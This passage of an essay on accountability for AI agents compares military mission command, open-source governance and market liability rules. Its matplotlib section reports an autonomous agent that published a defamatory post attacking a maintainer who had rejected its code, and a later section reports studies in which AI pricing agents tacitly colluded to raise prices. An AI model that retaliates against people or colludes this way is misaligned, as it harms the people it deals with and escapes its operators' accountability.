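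Modern networks make supervision easier still. The US Army Transformation and Training Command's *Mission Command*, a collection of research summaries, summarises a 2025 thesis by Major Salvatore Corrado on senior officers who have live battlefield data. According to Corrado, these officers feel compelled to step in when a subordinate's decision differs slightly from what they expected, which erodes trust and gets subordinates out of the habit of deciding. Captain Stephanie Albanese warned in the same year that AI could make this worse by giving every level of command the same picture at the same moment, which would remove a main reason for leaving decisions to the officer on the spot. Lieutenant Colonel Brough McDonald argues instead that a shared picture helps subordinates act independently. The summaries are evidence of a problem that officers recognise, but they contain no figures on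 how often senior officers interfere.

Moving control upwards is sometimes right. In *The Trouble with Mission Command*, Hill and Niemi (2017) argue that whoever best understands the situation should decide, whether that is a battalion commander at the front or a staff officer far away. Local commanders used to know most because news travelled slowly, but sensors have weakened that advantage. They also expected automation to push control upwards. If machines coordinate with each other at machine speed, a junior officer nearby cannot process information fast enough to correct them, so the meaningful decisions move to whoever designs and directs the whole system.

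A general who decides openly can answer for the decision, but it is harder to hold anyone accountable when he watches the feed and intervenes only occasionally. After a failure, the lieutenant can say he was waiting for the general to object, and the general can say he had left the matter to the lieutenant. In a 2021 paper in the Army's collection, Captain Esther Yoon argues that centralised operations centres make individuals afraid of risk and spread responsibility among large staffs, which is the problem of many hands again. The feed does help a forum in one way, because a commander who had video of his troops would struggle to argue that he neither knew what they were doing nor could stop it.

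### Giving the order to a machine

Jensen and Kwon think a soldier could state a commander's intent to an autonomous swarm, provided the algorithm and the soldier share enough points of reference. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) develops this idea and proposes it as a replacement for "meaningful human control", a common standard in debates about autonomous weapons. Under that standard, a human supervises the system directly and can intervene. But an enemy can jam the link this supervision needs, and waiting for a human gives up the speed that armies want from autonomy. Under meaningful human command, the commander states the intent and the limits, and the machine works out the method. It may also divide the task and delegate the parts to other machines.

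They illustrate this with a fictional evacuation in which a driverless vehicle has to carry an unconscious soldier to a field hospital. The commander chooses one of three routes and tells the vehicle to put concealment before speed, to report if its risk of detection rises above a limit, and to notify him if leaving the route would add more than 5% to the journey. A fallen tree then blocks the track. The detour would add 7%, so the vehicle sends a request for guidance, but the message fails. The vehicle takes the detour anyway, and the commander approves when he finds out.

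Hepworth and colleagues use the story to revise a 2020 assessment by Robert Bunker of which principles of mission command a machine can meet.

| Principle | Bunker | Hepworth and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual trust | No | No |
| Shared understanding | Depends on context | Yes, as functional confidence |
| Commander's intent | Depends on context | Yes |
| Mission orders | Depends on context | Yes |
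| Disciplined initiative | Depends on context | Yes, within functional bounds |
| Risk acceptance | Yes | Yes |

The four upgrades rest on an invented story in which the soldier survives. If the soldier had bled to death on the detour, the same choice would look like a machine breaking a clear limit. The answer on mission orders is the most convincing, because software can compare a delay with the 5% limit. Determining when the purpose justifies exceeding that limit is much harder, and an invented success cannot show that a real vehicle would do it correctly.

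The "yes" for shared understanding is weaker. Hepworth and colleagues write that machines' understanding is "neither measured, formalised, nor even defined", so the commander has only confidence that the vehicle will behave as it did in tests. The "yes" for risk acceptance is also doubtful. The vehicle can calculate a risk, but in an army the person who accepts a risk must answer for it if things go wrong.

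### What does not pass down the chain

In *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It*, Nichols (2026), a cyber officer in the US Air Force, observes that people who receive delegated authority become answerable for how they use it, so they have always shared the commander's burden. An AI agent can pass a task to a second agent, which passes part of it to a third, but none of them becomes answerable for it. The air force can retrain, relieve or punish a person who fails. It can withdraw an agent, but the agent has no career to lose and, in law, no guilty mind. Nichols concludes that the share of the burden human subordinates would have carried falls on the commander who fielded the agents, even for tasks that no human wrote.

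This is a sound account of who ought to answer, but much of mission command is missing when the subordinate is an AI agent. The captain trusts her lieutenant partly because they trained together and he has something to lose. For an agent she has only test results, which may not apply outside the test conditions. In Filler's example, an algorithm trained in cities flags certain behaviour as hostile, and then flags ordinary civilians for the same behaviour in the countryside. The algorithm has worked as designed, and the fault lies with the person who relied on its certificate in the countryside.

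Ramos goes further and argues that AI computes but does not judge, and so cannot tell whether a child crouching by a road is playing, hiding or planting a bomb. Others, such as the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, regard such gaps as temporary. AI is progressing rapidly, which is a reason to be cautious about claiming that a machine can never do something. But even if an agent perceived the child perfectly, nobody could hold it accountable for what it did next. A human subordinate can also refuse an unlawful order and expect to defend the refusal. In a 2024 thesis summarised in the Army's collection, Dash Dalrymple warns that armies lose this check when they delegate decisions to AI.

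Punishing the commander is also legally difficult. Article 28 makes commanders liable for crimes that their forces commit. A machine that kills civilians by mistake has committed no crime, because it has no guilty mind. Unless a human subordinate committed one, there was no crime for the commander to prevent or punish. Prosecutors would have to charge the commander for his own decision to use the weapon and prove what he intended or knew. So the commander may bear the burden that Nichols describes in military discipline and in morality without bearing it in criminal law.

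Filler denies that this amounts to a gap. He argues that no weapon has ever needed intentions, because those belong to the commander who authorises its use, and that international humanitarian law requires the commander to foresee its effects reasonably well. If he can't, he should not use it. This rule works well for one weapon with a defined target and area. It is much harder to follow for a commander whose agents create further agents, since he may not know what tasks they will set. Applied consistently, the rule would forbid him to field such a chain of agents until tests had shown what it tends to do.

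Accountability may also fall on the wrong commander. Filler warns that senior leaders can claim they had too little knowledge or control, and so push accountability down to people who had even less. A lieutenant who must use an agent that headquarters selected is badly placed to answer for its design. Hepworth and colleagues do not entirely settle who should answer. They say that humans retain accountability, but they also want to ensure it at the level of the whole military unit, which, unlike an officer, cannot be tried by court-martial.

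### American policy at the end of 2026

*Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, governs US autonomous weapons and requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force. President Trump has ordered the Department of Defense to replace this version.

Trump ordered the update in June 2026, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The update is meant to ensure that AI systems "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". It was due within 90 days, with yearly reviews after that. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* put the deadline in early September, but no updated directive appears to be public as of early December.

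The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) promises "clear lines of accountability" under the constitutional chain of command. The memorandum's accountability clause is narrower. It makes commanders and agency heads accountable for duties concerning free speech, ideological bias, surveillance and privacy, but contains no rule about who answers when an autonomous weapon kills the wrong people. The memorandum also creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government in court. The introduction to Nguyen and Horowitz's *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* notes that the memorandum places accountability within the military chain of command and not with external regulators. Commanders therefore answer mainly to their superior officers, who may have approved the system themselves.

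Congress could change this. Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill to keep lethal force under human authority, according to a June report by O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*.

The Pentagon is planning a new headquarters for drones and robots, the Autonomous Warfare Command. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced it on 30 September as the military's twelfth combatant command, according to *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’* (Peniston, 2026). It does not exist yet and needs authorisation from Congress. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports on a memo of 30 November that sets deadlines of 7 January 2027 for nominating a commander and 1 October 2027 for reaching initial operational capability. If Congress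 does not act, the memo's two signatories wrote, the defense secretary can delegate the authorities he already has.

The command's approved mission is largely to work with industry to build and sustain large numbers of cheap unmanned systems. If commanders elsewhere use those systems and something fails, one headquarters could be accountable for the machine and another for the order given to it, rather like a developer and a deployer.

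### The refund as a delegated mission

If the shop adopted mission command, the director would answer for the misdirected refund. She would also have to state an intent that her staff and the agents could act on. At present the orchestrator has little more than a limit of 5,000 euros. An order in the military style might read:

*Return each customer's money to the person who paid it. Never pay an account that does not belong to the customer on the order. Stop and ask if two records fit.*

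The agents could still choose how to search and in what sequence to check the details. The first sentence might be enough for a good human clerk, because anyone who understood it would check the order number before sending 4,000 euros. The director should not rely on the orchestrator to infer that. She can have engineers turn the second sentence into a check that can block the payment whatever the orchestrator concludes, and the third into a rule that the retrieval agent cannot skip.

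Command by negation would help only if the shop changed what the supervising manager sees. An hour's notice that the system is about to pay 4,000 euros to Anna Keller would give him no reason to object unless it also showed that two customers have that name and that the order number belongs to the other Anna Keller.

Both managers would answer to the director, one for the policy he wrote and the other for how he supervised the system. The vendor would answer for what its contract promised. The director's distance from the payment would be a poor excuse, since she could have halted the whole system from her desk. A human clerk who picked the wrong record would have had to explain the choice to her, but the retrieval agent leaves only a log, so she has to work out the explanation herself.

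## Open-source projects: contributors sign and maintainers decide

Open-source software comes with a licence that lets anyone read, use, change and share its code. A project's maintainers have authority over the official version, but they can rarely give contributors orders, because many are volunteers and others work for companies that the project does not control. Maintainers mostly decide which contributions to accept. Accountability therefore attaches to each proposed change and to the person who proposes it.

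### From proposal to release

The Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, used to require contributors to name any AI model that helped them. In July, Brauner (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants*, proposed that they write only "Assisted-by: LLM", arguing that naming models gave companies free advertising and added little useful information. He sent the change to a public mailing list with his reasons and a "Signed-off-by" line. Three other developers added their names as reviewers. Jonathan Corbet, who maintains the kernel's documentation, accepted the change and added his own sign-off. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, collects such changes from maintainers like Corbet and releases the official kernel.

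The sign-off refers to the Developer Certificate of Origin, which the kernel adopted in 2004 after the company SCO claimed that Linux contained its code. Virtually all projects hosted by the Linux Foundation now require it, according to the foundation's *Developer Certificate of Origin (DCO)*. The signer certifies that she wrote at least part of the contribution and has the right to submit it under the project's licence, according to the Eclipse Foundation's *Developer Certificate of Origin*. She can instead certify that it builds on earlier work with a suitable licence, or that she received it from someone who certified it. The last option suits a maintainer such as Corbet, who passes on other people's work. Every signer also agrees that the project may keep a public record of the contribution and her sign-off indefinitely, according to Linux kernel documentation.

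The certificate covers where code came from, not whether it works. Projects rely on review to check that, but review is less thorough than it looks. Farrag and Saber (2026) point out in *Where Accountability Lives* that an approval shows that someone with authority approved a change, but not what that person understood. They cite Bacchelli and Bird, who sorted 570 review comments at Microsoft and found that only 14% concerned defects. Review still seems to help. In three open-source projects, McIntosh and colleagues found more defects after release in components with little participation in review.

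An open-source licence lets anyone who dislikes a maintainer's decisions copy the whole project and continue it under another name, which programmers call forking. In 2010, developers of the office suite OpenOffice who distrusted its new owner, Oracle, left and used the OpenOffice code to start LibreOffice.

In Bovens's terms, a contributor is an actor who has to explain a change to a forum of reviewers and maintainers before it takes effect. They can reject the change, stop trusting her or ban her. A maintainer has to explain less. Other developers can question him in public and leave if his answers are poor, but leaving is difficult, and most users could not run a fork themselves.

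None of this compensates people harmed by faulty code. The kernel's licence, version 2 of the GNU General Public License, provides the software without warranty and excludes liability for damages as far as the law allows. Other common open-source licences contain similar terms. These terms are reasonable for code given away free, since few volunteers would publish it if they had to pay whenever it failed. But an injured person then has to seek compensation from whoever sold or used the software, who may know much less about the fault than the person who wrote the code.

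### One leader or a vote

Python's creator, Guido van Rossum, had the final say over changes to the programming language for almost three decades, under the joking title "benevolent dictator for life". He gave up the role in July 2018, worn out by a bitter dispute over a small addition to the language. Python's core developers then voted to replace him with a five-person steering council. They elect its members and can dismiss them by a two-thirds vote. No more than two members may work for the same employer.

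Under van Rossum, everyone knew who made the decisions, but the developers had no formal way to remove him. The council answers to the developers, who can dismiss it, and its five members can still explain a decision together, as a cabinet does.

It is harder to get an explanation from a large electorate. Debian, a version of Linux that volunteers maintain, lets its roughly one thousand developers overrule their elected leader by a vote, and since 2022 it has kept individual votes secret. That protects voters from harassment, but nobody has to give reasons for a vote that turns out badly. At the Apache Software Foundation, one qualified voter can veto a code change, but the veto counts only if it comes with a technical justification. This gives whoever wrote the change something to answer, but the rule also lets one stubborn person hold up the rest.

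### The false maintainer of xz

All these arrangements assume that contributors care about their standing. Someone exploited that assumption in xz, a set of compression tools found on most Linux systems.

Lasse Collin maintained xz largely alone. In 2021, an account named Jia Tan began to send him useful changes. The next year, other accounts, which nobody has since linked to real people, complained about slow progress and pressed Collin to share the work. He replied that long-term mental health problems had limited what he could do, and reminded them that xz was an unpaid hobby project. He gave Jia Tan more and more authority, and by 2023 Jia Tan was publishing releases.

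In February 2024, Jia Tan released a version of xz with a hidden backdoor. On some systems, it would have let whoever held a secret key run commands through SSH, which administrators use to log in to remote machines. Jia Tan had disguised most of the malicious code as test data. The script that activated it was in the downloadable package but not in the public repository, where other developers would normally look. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, noticed that logins were taking about half a second too long. He traced the delay to xz and published his findings on 29 March, before the backdoor reached the stable versions of the major Linux systems.

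The public record helped investigators reconstruct what the account had done, but it didn't lead them to a person. The threat of losing good standing deters only people who want to keep it, and Jia Tan had built it up over two years in order to abuse it. Asking for a signature would not have solved this. The Linux kernel project's instructions once required a real name, but the project changed this to "a known identity". Torvalds explained that a sign-off had to be something "we could check back with", but that the project had always accepted nicknames. Jia Tan would have passed as a known identity in this sense until someone needed to find the person behind the account.

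Collin was the obvious person to answer for the backdoor, and he did so by removing it and publishing information about the attack. But he had lacked the time that an accountable person needs, and the companies whose products depended on xz had given him little help. The attacker offered to become a second maintainer because that was a sensible remedy for Collin's overload.

### What the EU asks of stewards

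The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in October 2024, puts most of its duties on manufacturers, the companies that sell products with digital elements. A manufacturer that builds an open-source component into its product must take care that the component does not compromise the product's security. If the manufacturer finds a vulnerability in the component, it must report the vulnerability to the component's maintainers.

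The Act has lighter rules for an "open-source software steward", an organisation, such as a foundation, that gives sustained support to particular open-source products intended for commercial use. A steward must adopt and document a cybersecurity policy that encourages secure development and proper handling of vulnerabilities. It must also cooperate with the authorities that supervise the market and, to the extent that it is involved in development, report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting. The authorities can order a steward to correct a failure but cannot fine it. Under the Act as adopted, manufacturers had to begin reporting on 11 September 2026, and the article on stewards applies from 11 December 2027.

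Foundations will thus have to explain themselves to a public authority, though they will have little to fear from it. The Act would not have made Collin a steward, because a steward must be a legal person and he was an individual hobbyist. That spares people like him paperwork they could not manage, but it leaves the weakest projects dependent on manufacturers taking an interest in the components they use for free.

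### How projects have responded to AI

Maintainers could once assume that anyone who sent a large change had worked on it and could discuss it. Coding agents have made that assumption unsafe. *Agent or Human?* (2026) describes a proposal to an open-source media player that altered 95 files and added 8,770 lines. The contributor said that AI tools had only completed lines of code. The maintainer rejected the proposal as probably AI-generated, although nothing in it identified an agent. The paper also cites a dataset in which 5% of 6,618 proposals labelled as human work contained explicit signs of an agent, so a human's name on an account does not show that a human wrote the code.

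Most projects with a policy on AI allow it and set conditions for the person who submits the result. In September 2026, *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli, 2026) examined the 2,000 most popular repositories on GitHub, a site where developers store and share code. It found 245 with AI policies and added the policies of 36 well-known projects and organisations, for a total of 281.

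| Rule | Policies | Share of 281 |
|---|---|---|
| Permits or encourages AI in code | 234 | 83.3% |
| Requires a high level of human involvement | 189 | 67.3% |
| Requires contributors to disclose AI use | 137 | 48.8% |
| Makes the human contributor accountable | 122 | 43.4% |
| Forbids AI in comments and discussion | 78 | 27.8% |
| Forbids AI in code | 42 | 14.9% |

High involvement means that contributors must, for example, understand, test and explain what they submit. The overlaps that Hora and colleagues report imply that between 52 and 122 policies require both high involvement and accountability. No policy released contributors from accountability, though more than half did not mention it. These figures cover only projects with written AI policies, and the search found no AI policy in almost nine in ten of the popular repositories.

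More policies forbid AI in discussion than in code. One reason, according to *You can contribute if you* (Robles and German, 2026), is that tests can expose faulty code, but a report of a bug that doesn't exist looks like any other report until somebody spends time trying to reproduce it. Discussion is also where contributors account for their work. A maintainer who asks why a change is safe wants to learn whether the contributor knows, and a chatbot's answer doesn't show that. *To Ban or not to Ban?* (2026) describes accountability in these policies as a duty to explain and stand behind a contribution in review, not as blame. The database project CloudNativePG tells contributors that "The AI generated it" is never an acceptable answer.

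Projects that ban AI mostly do so to protect the maintainers who review contributions. Robles and German found that 42 of 209 projects had bans, and 34 of those cited the burden on maintainers. Fifteen raised a problem with certifying authorship. A contributor who signs the Developer Certificate of Origin vouches for where the code came from, but she may not know its origin if a model produced it.

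The Linux kernel accepts AI assistance, but under its documentation's *AI Coding Assistants*, AI agents must not add a "Signed-off-by" line, because only humans can legally certify the origin of code. The human who submits the change must review everything the AI generated, check the licensing, sign, and take full responsibility. When an assistant looks for bugs, a human must send its report. These requirements go well beyond the original certificate, which never required the signer to have understood the code.

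The rule entered the documentation with Linux 7.0, after a 2025 meeting of maintainers, according to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026). Sasha Levin, the developer who wrote it, had promised to write a rule but not to enforce it. Enforcement would be difficult because a signature looks the same whether or not the signer has read the code.

Companies that sell coding tools add to this difficulty. Farrag and Saber compared the documentation of four such tools with the contracts that govern them. Cursor's terms make the user responsible for evaluating its suggestions, but according to its documentation, Cursor can evaluate them and record an approval itself. They found no document describing a record that would show the user had done the evaluation. A user can therefore be responsible by contract for a judgement she never made.

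When an agent works without supervision, no person even clicks the button to submit its work. Robles and German list among their concerns that for such contributions "Accountability is unassignable", because an agent can begin and submit work without a human directing that particular submission. They did not measure this, but included it in a framework they built from the policies and their own reasoning. They advise projects either to require a human operator who accepts accountability or to reject the agent's work. Somebody installed the agent, gave it an account and left it running, so "unassignable" is too strong if it means that nobody could answer for the work. The project still has to find out who that person is, which is difficult, and a case from February 2026 shows how far a determined maintainer could get.

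### The agent that attacked a maintainer

Matplotlib is a popular library for drawing charts in Python. *Regulating the Machine Contributor* (Manita and Amari, 2026) reports that an account called crabby-rathbun proposed a small speed improvement to the library on 9 February 2026. Willison (2026) noted that the proposal answered a request labelled "Good first issue", a label that projects use for tasks suited to newcomers. The account belonged to an AI agent running on OpenClaw, a program that lets agents act on the internet with little supervision. Matplotlib forbids agents to interact with the project directly, and Scott Shambaugh, one of its volunteer maintainers, closed the proposal on 11 February.

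The agent then published a blog post of about 1,100 words titled "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story". The post accused Shambaugh of being insecure and of guarding his own little domain. The agent linked to it from GitHub and later published an apology, but the original post stayed online.

Shambaugh investigated and reported on his blog, The Shamblog, that the agent had been active for 59 hours without a break and that its attack appeared eight hours into that stretch. This suggests that software was doing the work, but it does not show whether somebody had told it to retaliate.

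According to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*, the operator came forward in mid-February but stayed anonymous, and called the project a "social experiment". The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* reproduces the operator's statement. The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication, and described sending the agent only brief messages. When the agent reported a comment on its work, the operator usually replied, "you respond, dont ask me". After the agent reported angry reactions to the attack, the operator told it to act more professionally. The operator also shared the file that defined the agent's personality, which included an instruction not to "stand down" and described the agent as a programming god.

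Nobody has confirmed this account. Shambaugh had no logs beyond the agent's public activity on GitHub, and he could not tell whether the operator or the agent had written the more combative lines in the file. He put the odds at 75% that the agent wrote and published the attack without instruction or approval, 20% that the operator directed or approved it, and 5% that a human was posing as an AI. These estimates are his alone, and he was the target of the attack. He found some clues to the operator's location but did not publish them because he did not want a witch hunt.

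The operator's responsibility depends only partly on these odds. Even in the version of events most favourable to the operator, the operator chose to let an agent publish under its own account, told it not to ask, and kept it running for six days after the attack without explaining why. Thompson's test does not require the operator to have foreseen this particular post. An agent ordered not to back down was likely enough to offend someone when refused.

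But being responsible did not make the operator accountable, because nobody could question them by name or penalise them. Matplotlib could close the proposal, and the agent's account eventually went quiet at Shambaugh's request, but the operator could start again with another account. Shambaugh contrasted this with an error at the news site Ars Technica, whose article about the attack attributed AI-invented quotations to him. The site admitted the error, the reporter apologised, and readers knew whom to criticise.

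The same agent also sent code to SymPy, a library for algebra. SymPy's AI policy was written on the assumption that a human was operating the tool. According to Manita and Amari, someone wrote on the project's mailing list that with an agent "no human will be held accountable for what it's doing". Manita proposed a rule on autonomous agents, which the project had not adopted by May 2026. Of the six organisations he and Amari compared, only matplotlib and LLVM, which makes tools for building software, dealt with agents acting alone. A ban at least gives maintainers grounds to refuse an agent's work without first finding its owner.

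### Signing for the refund

Suppose the retrieval agent that chose the wrong Anna Keller uses a search tool that the shop downloaded from an open-source project. The project's maintainers owe the right Anna Keller nothing under the licence, and they didn't know anyone would use a name search to move money. They might explain how the tool handles identical names if the shop's engineers ask. The shop owes her the 4,000 euros because it chose to connect the tool to a payments agent.

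The shop could also adopt the sign-off for its own rules. The manager who wrote the refund policy would sign each change and give his reasons, and a colleague who understands the search would have to review the change before it took effect. No agent could sign for either of them. The manager would be accountable for the rule, and the reviewer for accepting it. When Anna Keller complained, the director could look up who had let a name match trigger a payment, who had approved it, and whether either of them had asked about customers with the same name.

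Treating each payment as a proposal that waits for a signature would make much less sense. Developers have time to argue about a change before release and can usually reverse a bad one, but the shop may never recover money transferred to a stranger.

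## Markets: no one in charge, and liability after harm

A market has no equivalent of the maintainers who accept or reject each change to an open-source project. Buyers and sellers strike their own bargains, no one has to approve the overall result, and anyone who suffers harm can sue afterwards. AI agents from different companies increasingly work together this way, so liability might have to take the place of the director or commander who would be in charge inside one organisation.

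### Prices, contracts and insurance

The economist Friedrich Hayek made the classic case for leaving decisions to a market in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). The knowledge an economy needs is scattered among people who know, for example, that a machine is idle or a ship is sailing half empty. Much of it would be out of date before a planner could collect it. Prices let people act on one another's knowledge without sharing it. In Hayek's example, if a tin mine closes or someone finds a new use for tin, the price rises and users everywhere economise, though hardly any of them know what happened.

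No one is accountable for the price of tin, though each trader has to honour his own contracts. A supplier who delivers bad tin has to compensate the buyer. People who have no contract with him, such as the neighbours of his smelter, can sue him if he harms them. Steven Shavell, an economist of law, argued in 1984 that liability has an advantage over regulation when companies understand their own risks better than a regulator does. A company that expects to pay for harm can choose its own precautions. If it buys insurance, the insurer has a reason to set higher premiums for careless customers.

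Liability after harm suits AI agents in one respect, because no regulator needs to know how a shop's retrieval agent searches for customers as long as the shop pays for the agent's errors. But Shavell also identified conditions in which liability works badly. The company may be unable to pay, or victims may not sue because each lost only a little or cannot tell who caused the loss. In markets, some harms also result from everyone's trades together, so no single trader is responsible for them.

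### The flash crash

On 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and largely recovered within about half an hour. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, investigated with the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures. Their staffs released their findings on 30 September, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*.

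Traders were already nervous about economic news from Europe, and buyers were scarce. To protect its portfolio against a fall, an asset manager set an algorithm to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth more than $4 billion. These are futures whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. The algorithm's target rate of sale was 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price.

High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts. These firms avoid holding large positions, so their programs soon began to sell too. Between 2:41 and 2:44 p.m., the combined selling pushed the price down about 3%, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. Other traders bought the cheap futures and sold shares, which spread the fall to the stock market.

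The high-frequency programs then passed the same contracts back and forth. In 14 seconds they traded over 27,000 contracts, about 49% of the total volume, but bought only about 200 more than they sold. This raised the volume, so the asset manager's algorithm, which was tied to volume, sold faster. At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) stopped trading in the E-Mini for five seconds, and its price began to recover. Meanwhile, some shares had traded for a cent and others for $100,000.

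In *Crash Cart*, his statement as a CFTC commissioner, Chilton (2010) wrote that "there was no one culprit". The CME called the asset manager's orders legitimate and noted that they made up 1.3% of the day's E-Mini volume, in a reply reproduced by the blog Misunderstood Finance (2010). Each program seems to have done roughly what its owner wanted. The owners controlled their own trades, but none controlled how one program affected the next.

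The exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from pre-crash prices. This undid the worst losses without anyone having to prove fault, but a trader who sold at 50% below the earlier price got nothing back. The SEC also approved automatic pauses for individual shares that moved too far too quickly. Changes like these pauses resemble Thompson's design responsibility, since they alter a dangerous structure when no individual's fault explains the harm.

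Prosecutors eventually charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' home near Heathrow Airport, according to Fortune's *‘Flash Crash’ Trader Pleads Guilty to Fraud* (2016). In his plea agreement, he admitted placing large orders on one side of the E-Mini market to give a false impression of interest, a practice called spoofing, as the law firm Greenberg Traurig (2016) explains. He did this over five years and earned $12.8 million, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Navinder Sarao pleads guilty to spoofing and wire fraud* (2016).

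Sarao faced 22 charges with a combined maximum of 380 years in prison. He pleaded guilty to one count of spoofing and one of wire fraud, then helped the government identify other cheats. In January 2020 a judge sentenced him to a year of home detention. The Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020) says only that his trades "may have contributed" to the crash. He was guilty of deceiving other traders, which he also did on days when no crash followed, so his conviction does not settle who is accountable for the crash.

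### Knight Capital

Knight Capital, a large American broker, used an automated router to divide customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to the market. In July 2012, Knight installed new code on the router's eight servers. Feldman's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* recounts that a technician failed to copy the code to one server and nobody checked his work. The old code on that server had once stopped sending orders after it filled the customer's order, but Knight had moved that feature years earlier and never retested the code.

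On 1 August, the server began sending orders without stopping. While processing 212 small customer orders, the router made over 4 million trades in 154 stocks within 45 minutes, according to the SEC's order against the firm. Knight's staff had received 97 automatic emails about an error before the market opened, but did not act on them. During the emergency, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which made the problem worse. Knight lost more than $460 million and merged with a competitor the next year.

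The SEC could judge Knight by its controls, without having to work out what the software had "decided". WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* explains that the SEC's market access rule requires brokers who trade directly on an exchange to maintain controls reasonably designed to manage the risks. The SEC adopted the rule in 2010, and it took effect in 2011. According to the SEC, Knight had mostly checked that its existing controls worked, and had not considered how the router might malfunction. Its chief executive had also failed to certify in 2012 that the controls complied with the rule. In October 2013 Knight agreed to pay $12 million and hire an independent consultant.

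Responsibility was easier to establish at Knight than in the flash crash because one company owned the server, the faulty code and the records. The rule had also given Knight a duty before anything went wrong, so the SEC only had to compare what Knight did with what the rule required. In the flash crash, the chain of causes ran through many firms, and none had a duty to control all of it. The SEC charged Knight and not the technician, which was fair, because the larger problem was that the firm could lose $460 million when one person forgot to copy a file.

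Knight's trading loss was almost 40 times its fine, so the firm already had a strong financial reason to prevent such an error, and it still failed to. Liability deters only if the people in charge see the risk.

### When the traders are AI agents

Experiments with AI agents show the same gap without any crash. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Emilio Calvano and colleagues let simple learning programs set prices against each other in a simulated market. Although the programs could not communicate and nobody told them to cooperate, they learned to charge more than the competitive price. If one undercut the other, both cut their prices for a while and then gradually raised them again, which made undercutting unprofitable.

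Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer (2024) found that large language models also set high prices, in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*. Harmless-looking changes to the wording of the instructions affected how high the prices went. Competition law mostly punishes sellers who coordinate, so if each seller only told its own agent to earn a good long-term profit, customers may overpay and have no one to sue.

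Microsoft's researchers built a larger simulation, *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), in which agents for customers dealt with agents for businesses. The customers' agents strongly favoured the first offer they received, so a fast reply gave a business 10 to 30 times the advantage that a better product did. Hayek's argument depends on buyers who compare prices, and these agents hardly did. Newer models may well shop more carefully, but more capable agents would not necessarily solve the pricing problem, because sellers benefit from high prices.

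### Dividing a loss of 100,000 dollars

When a harm does have identifiable causes, the law has several ways to decide who pays. Suppose a developer builds an AI agent that controls heating. A property-services company, the deployer, runs it in other people's buildings. A landlord, the user, tells it to cut costs in an empty flat. On a freezing night the agent turns the heating off, a pipe bursts, and the water ruins $100,000 worth of a neighbour's furniture.

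Under *negligence*, people pay for harm they caused by failing to take reasonable care. If the landlord ignored a frost warning and the two companies were careful, he owes the full $100,000. If everyone was careful, the neighbour bears the loss. *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents without Intentions* (Ayres and Balkin, 2024) recommends objective standards of this kind for AI, because a law that requires intent might let people escape liability by using software that has none.

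*Vicarious liability* makes an employer pay for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work. If the deployer's technician carelessly set the minimum temperature too low, the deployer owes the $100,000 even if it trained him well. An AI agent is not legally an employee, so the doctrine does not automatically apply when an agent makes the same mistake.

Under *strict product liability*, a producer has to pay for harm caused by a defect in its product, even if the producer was careful. The neighbour has to prove that the heating agent was defective, but not that the developer was careless.

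If several parties are liable, the law also has to decide how much each one owes. Suppose a court finds the developer 50% at fault, the deployer 30% and the landlord 20%. With *several liability*, each owes only its own share. With *joint and several liability*, the neighbour can collect the whole sum from any of them, and whoever pays can then try to recover the others' shares. The difference matters most when one of them is bankrupt.

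| Rule and situation | Developer | Deployer | Landlord | Neighbour's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence, only the landlord careless | 0 | 0 | $100,000 | 0 |
| Negligence, everyone careful | 0 | 0 | 0 | $100,000 |
| Vicarious liability, deployer's technician careless | 0 | $100,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Strict product liability, agent defective | $100,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Several liability, developer bankrupt | 0 | $30,000 | $20,000 | $50,000 |
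| Joint and several liability, developer bankrupt | 0 | $80,000 | $20,000 | 0 |

In the last row, the neighbour collects everything from the deployer, which recovers $20,000 from the landlord and nothing from the bankrupt developer. This is hard on the deployer, which was 30% at fault, but somebody has to bear the developer's share, and the neighbour was not at fault.

Herbosch (2025) reports in *Liability for AI Agents* that many scholars think AI is too opaque and unpredictable for such rules, a view he calls "technological exceptionalism". The heating case gives some reason to doubt that view, since a court could apply all these doctrines to it. The doctrines are harder to apply to chains of agents. Anita Srinivasan, writing for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal, notes that an orchestrator may choose other companies' agents while it is running, so no human selected the combination that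 did the damage. The law on defective components assumes that a manufacturer knew which parts it was assembling. A court also cannot divide fault among three developers without a record of what their agents passed to one another.

### The law at the end of 2026

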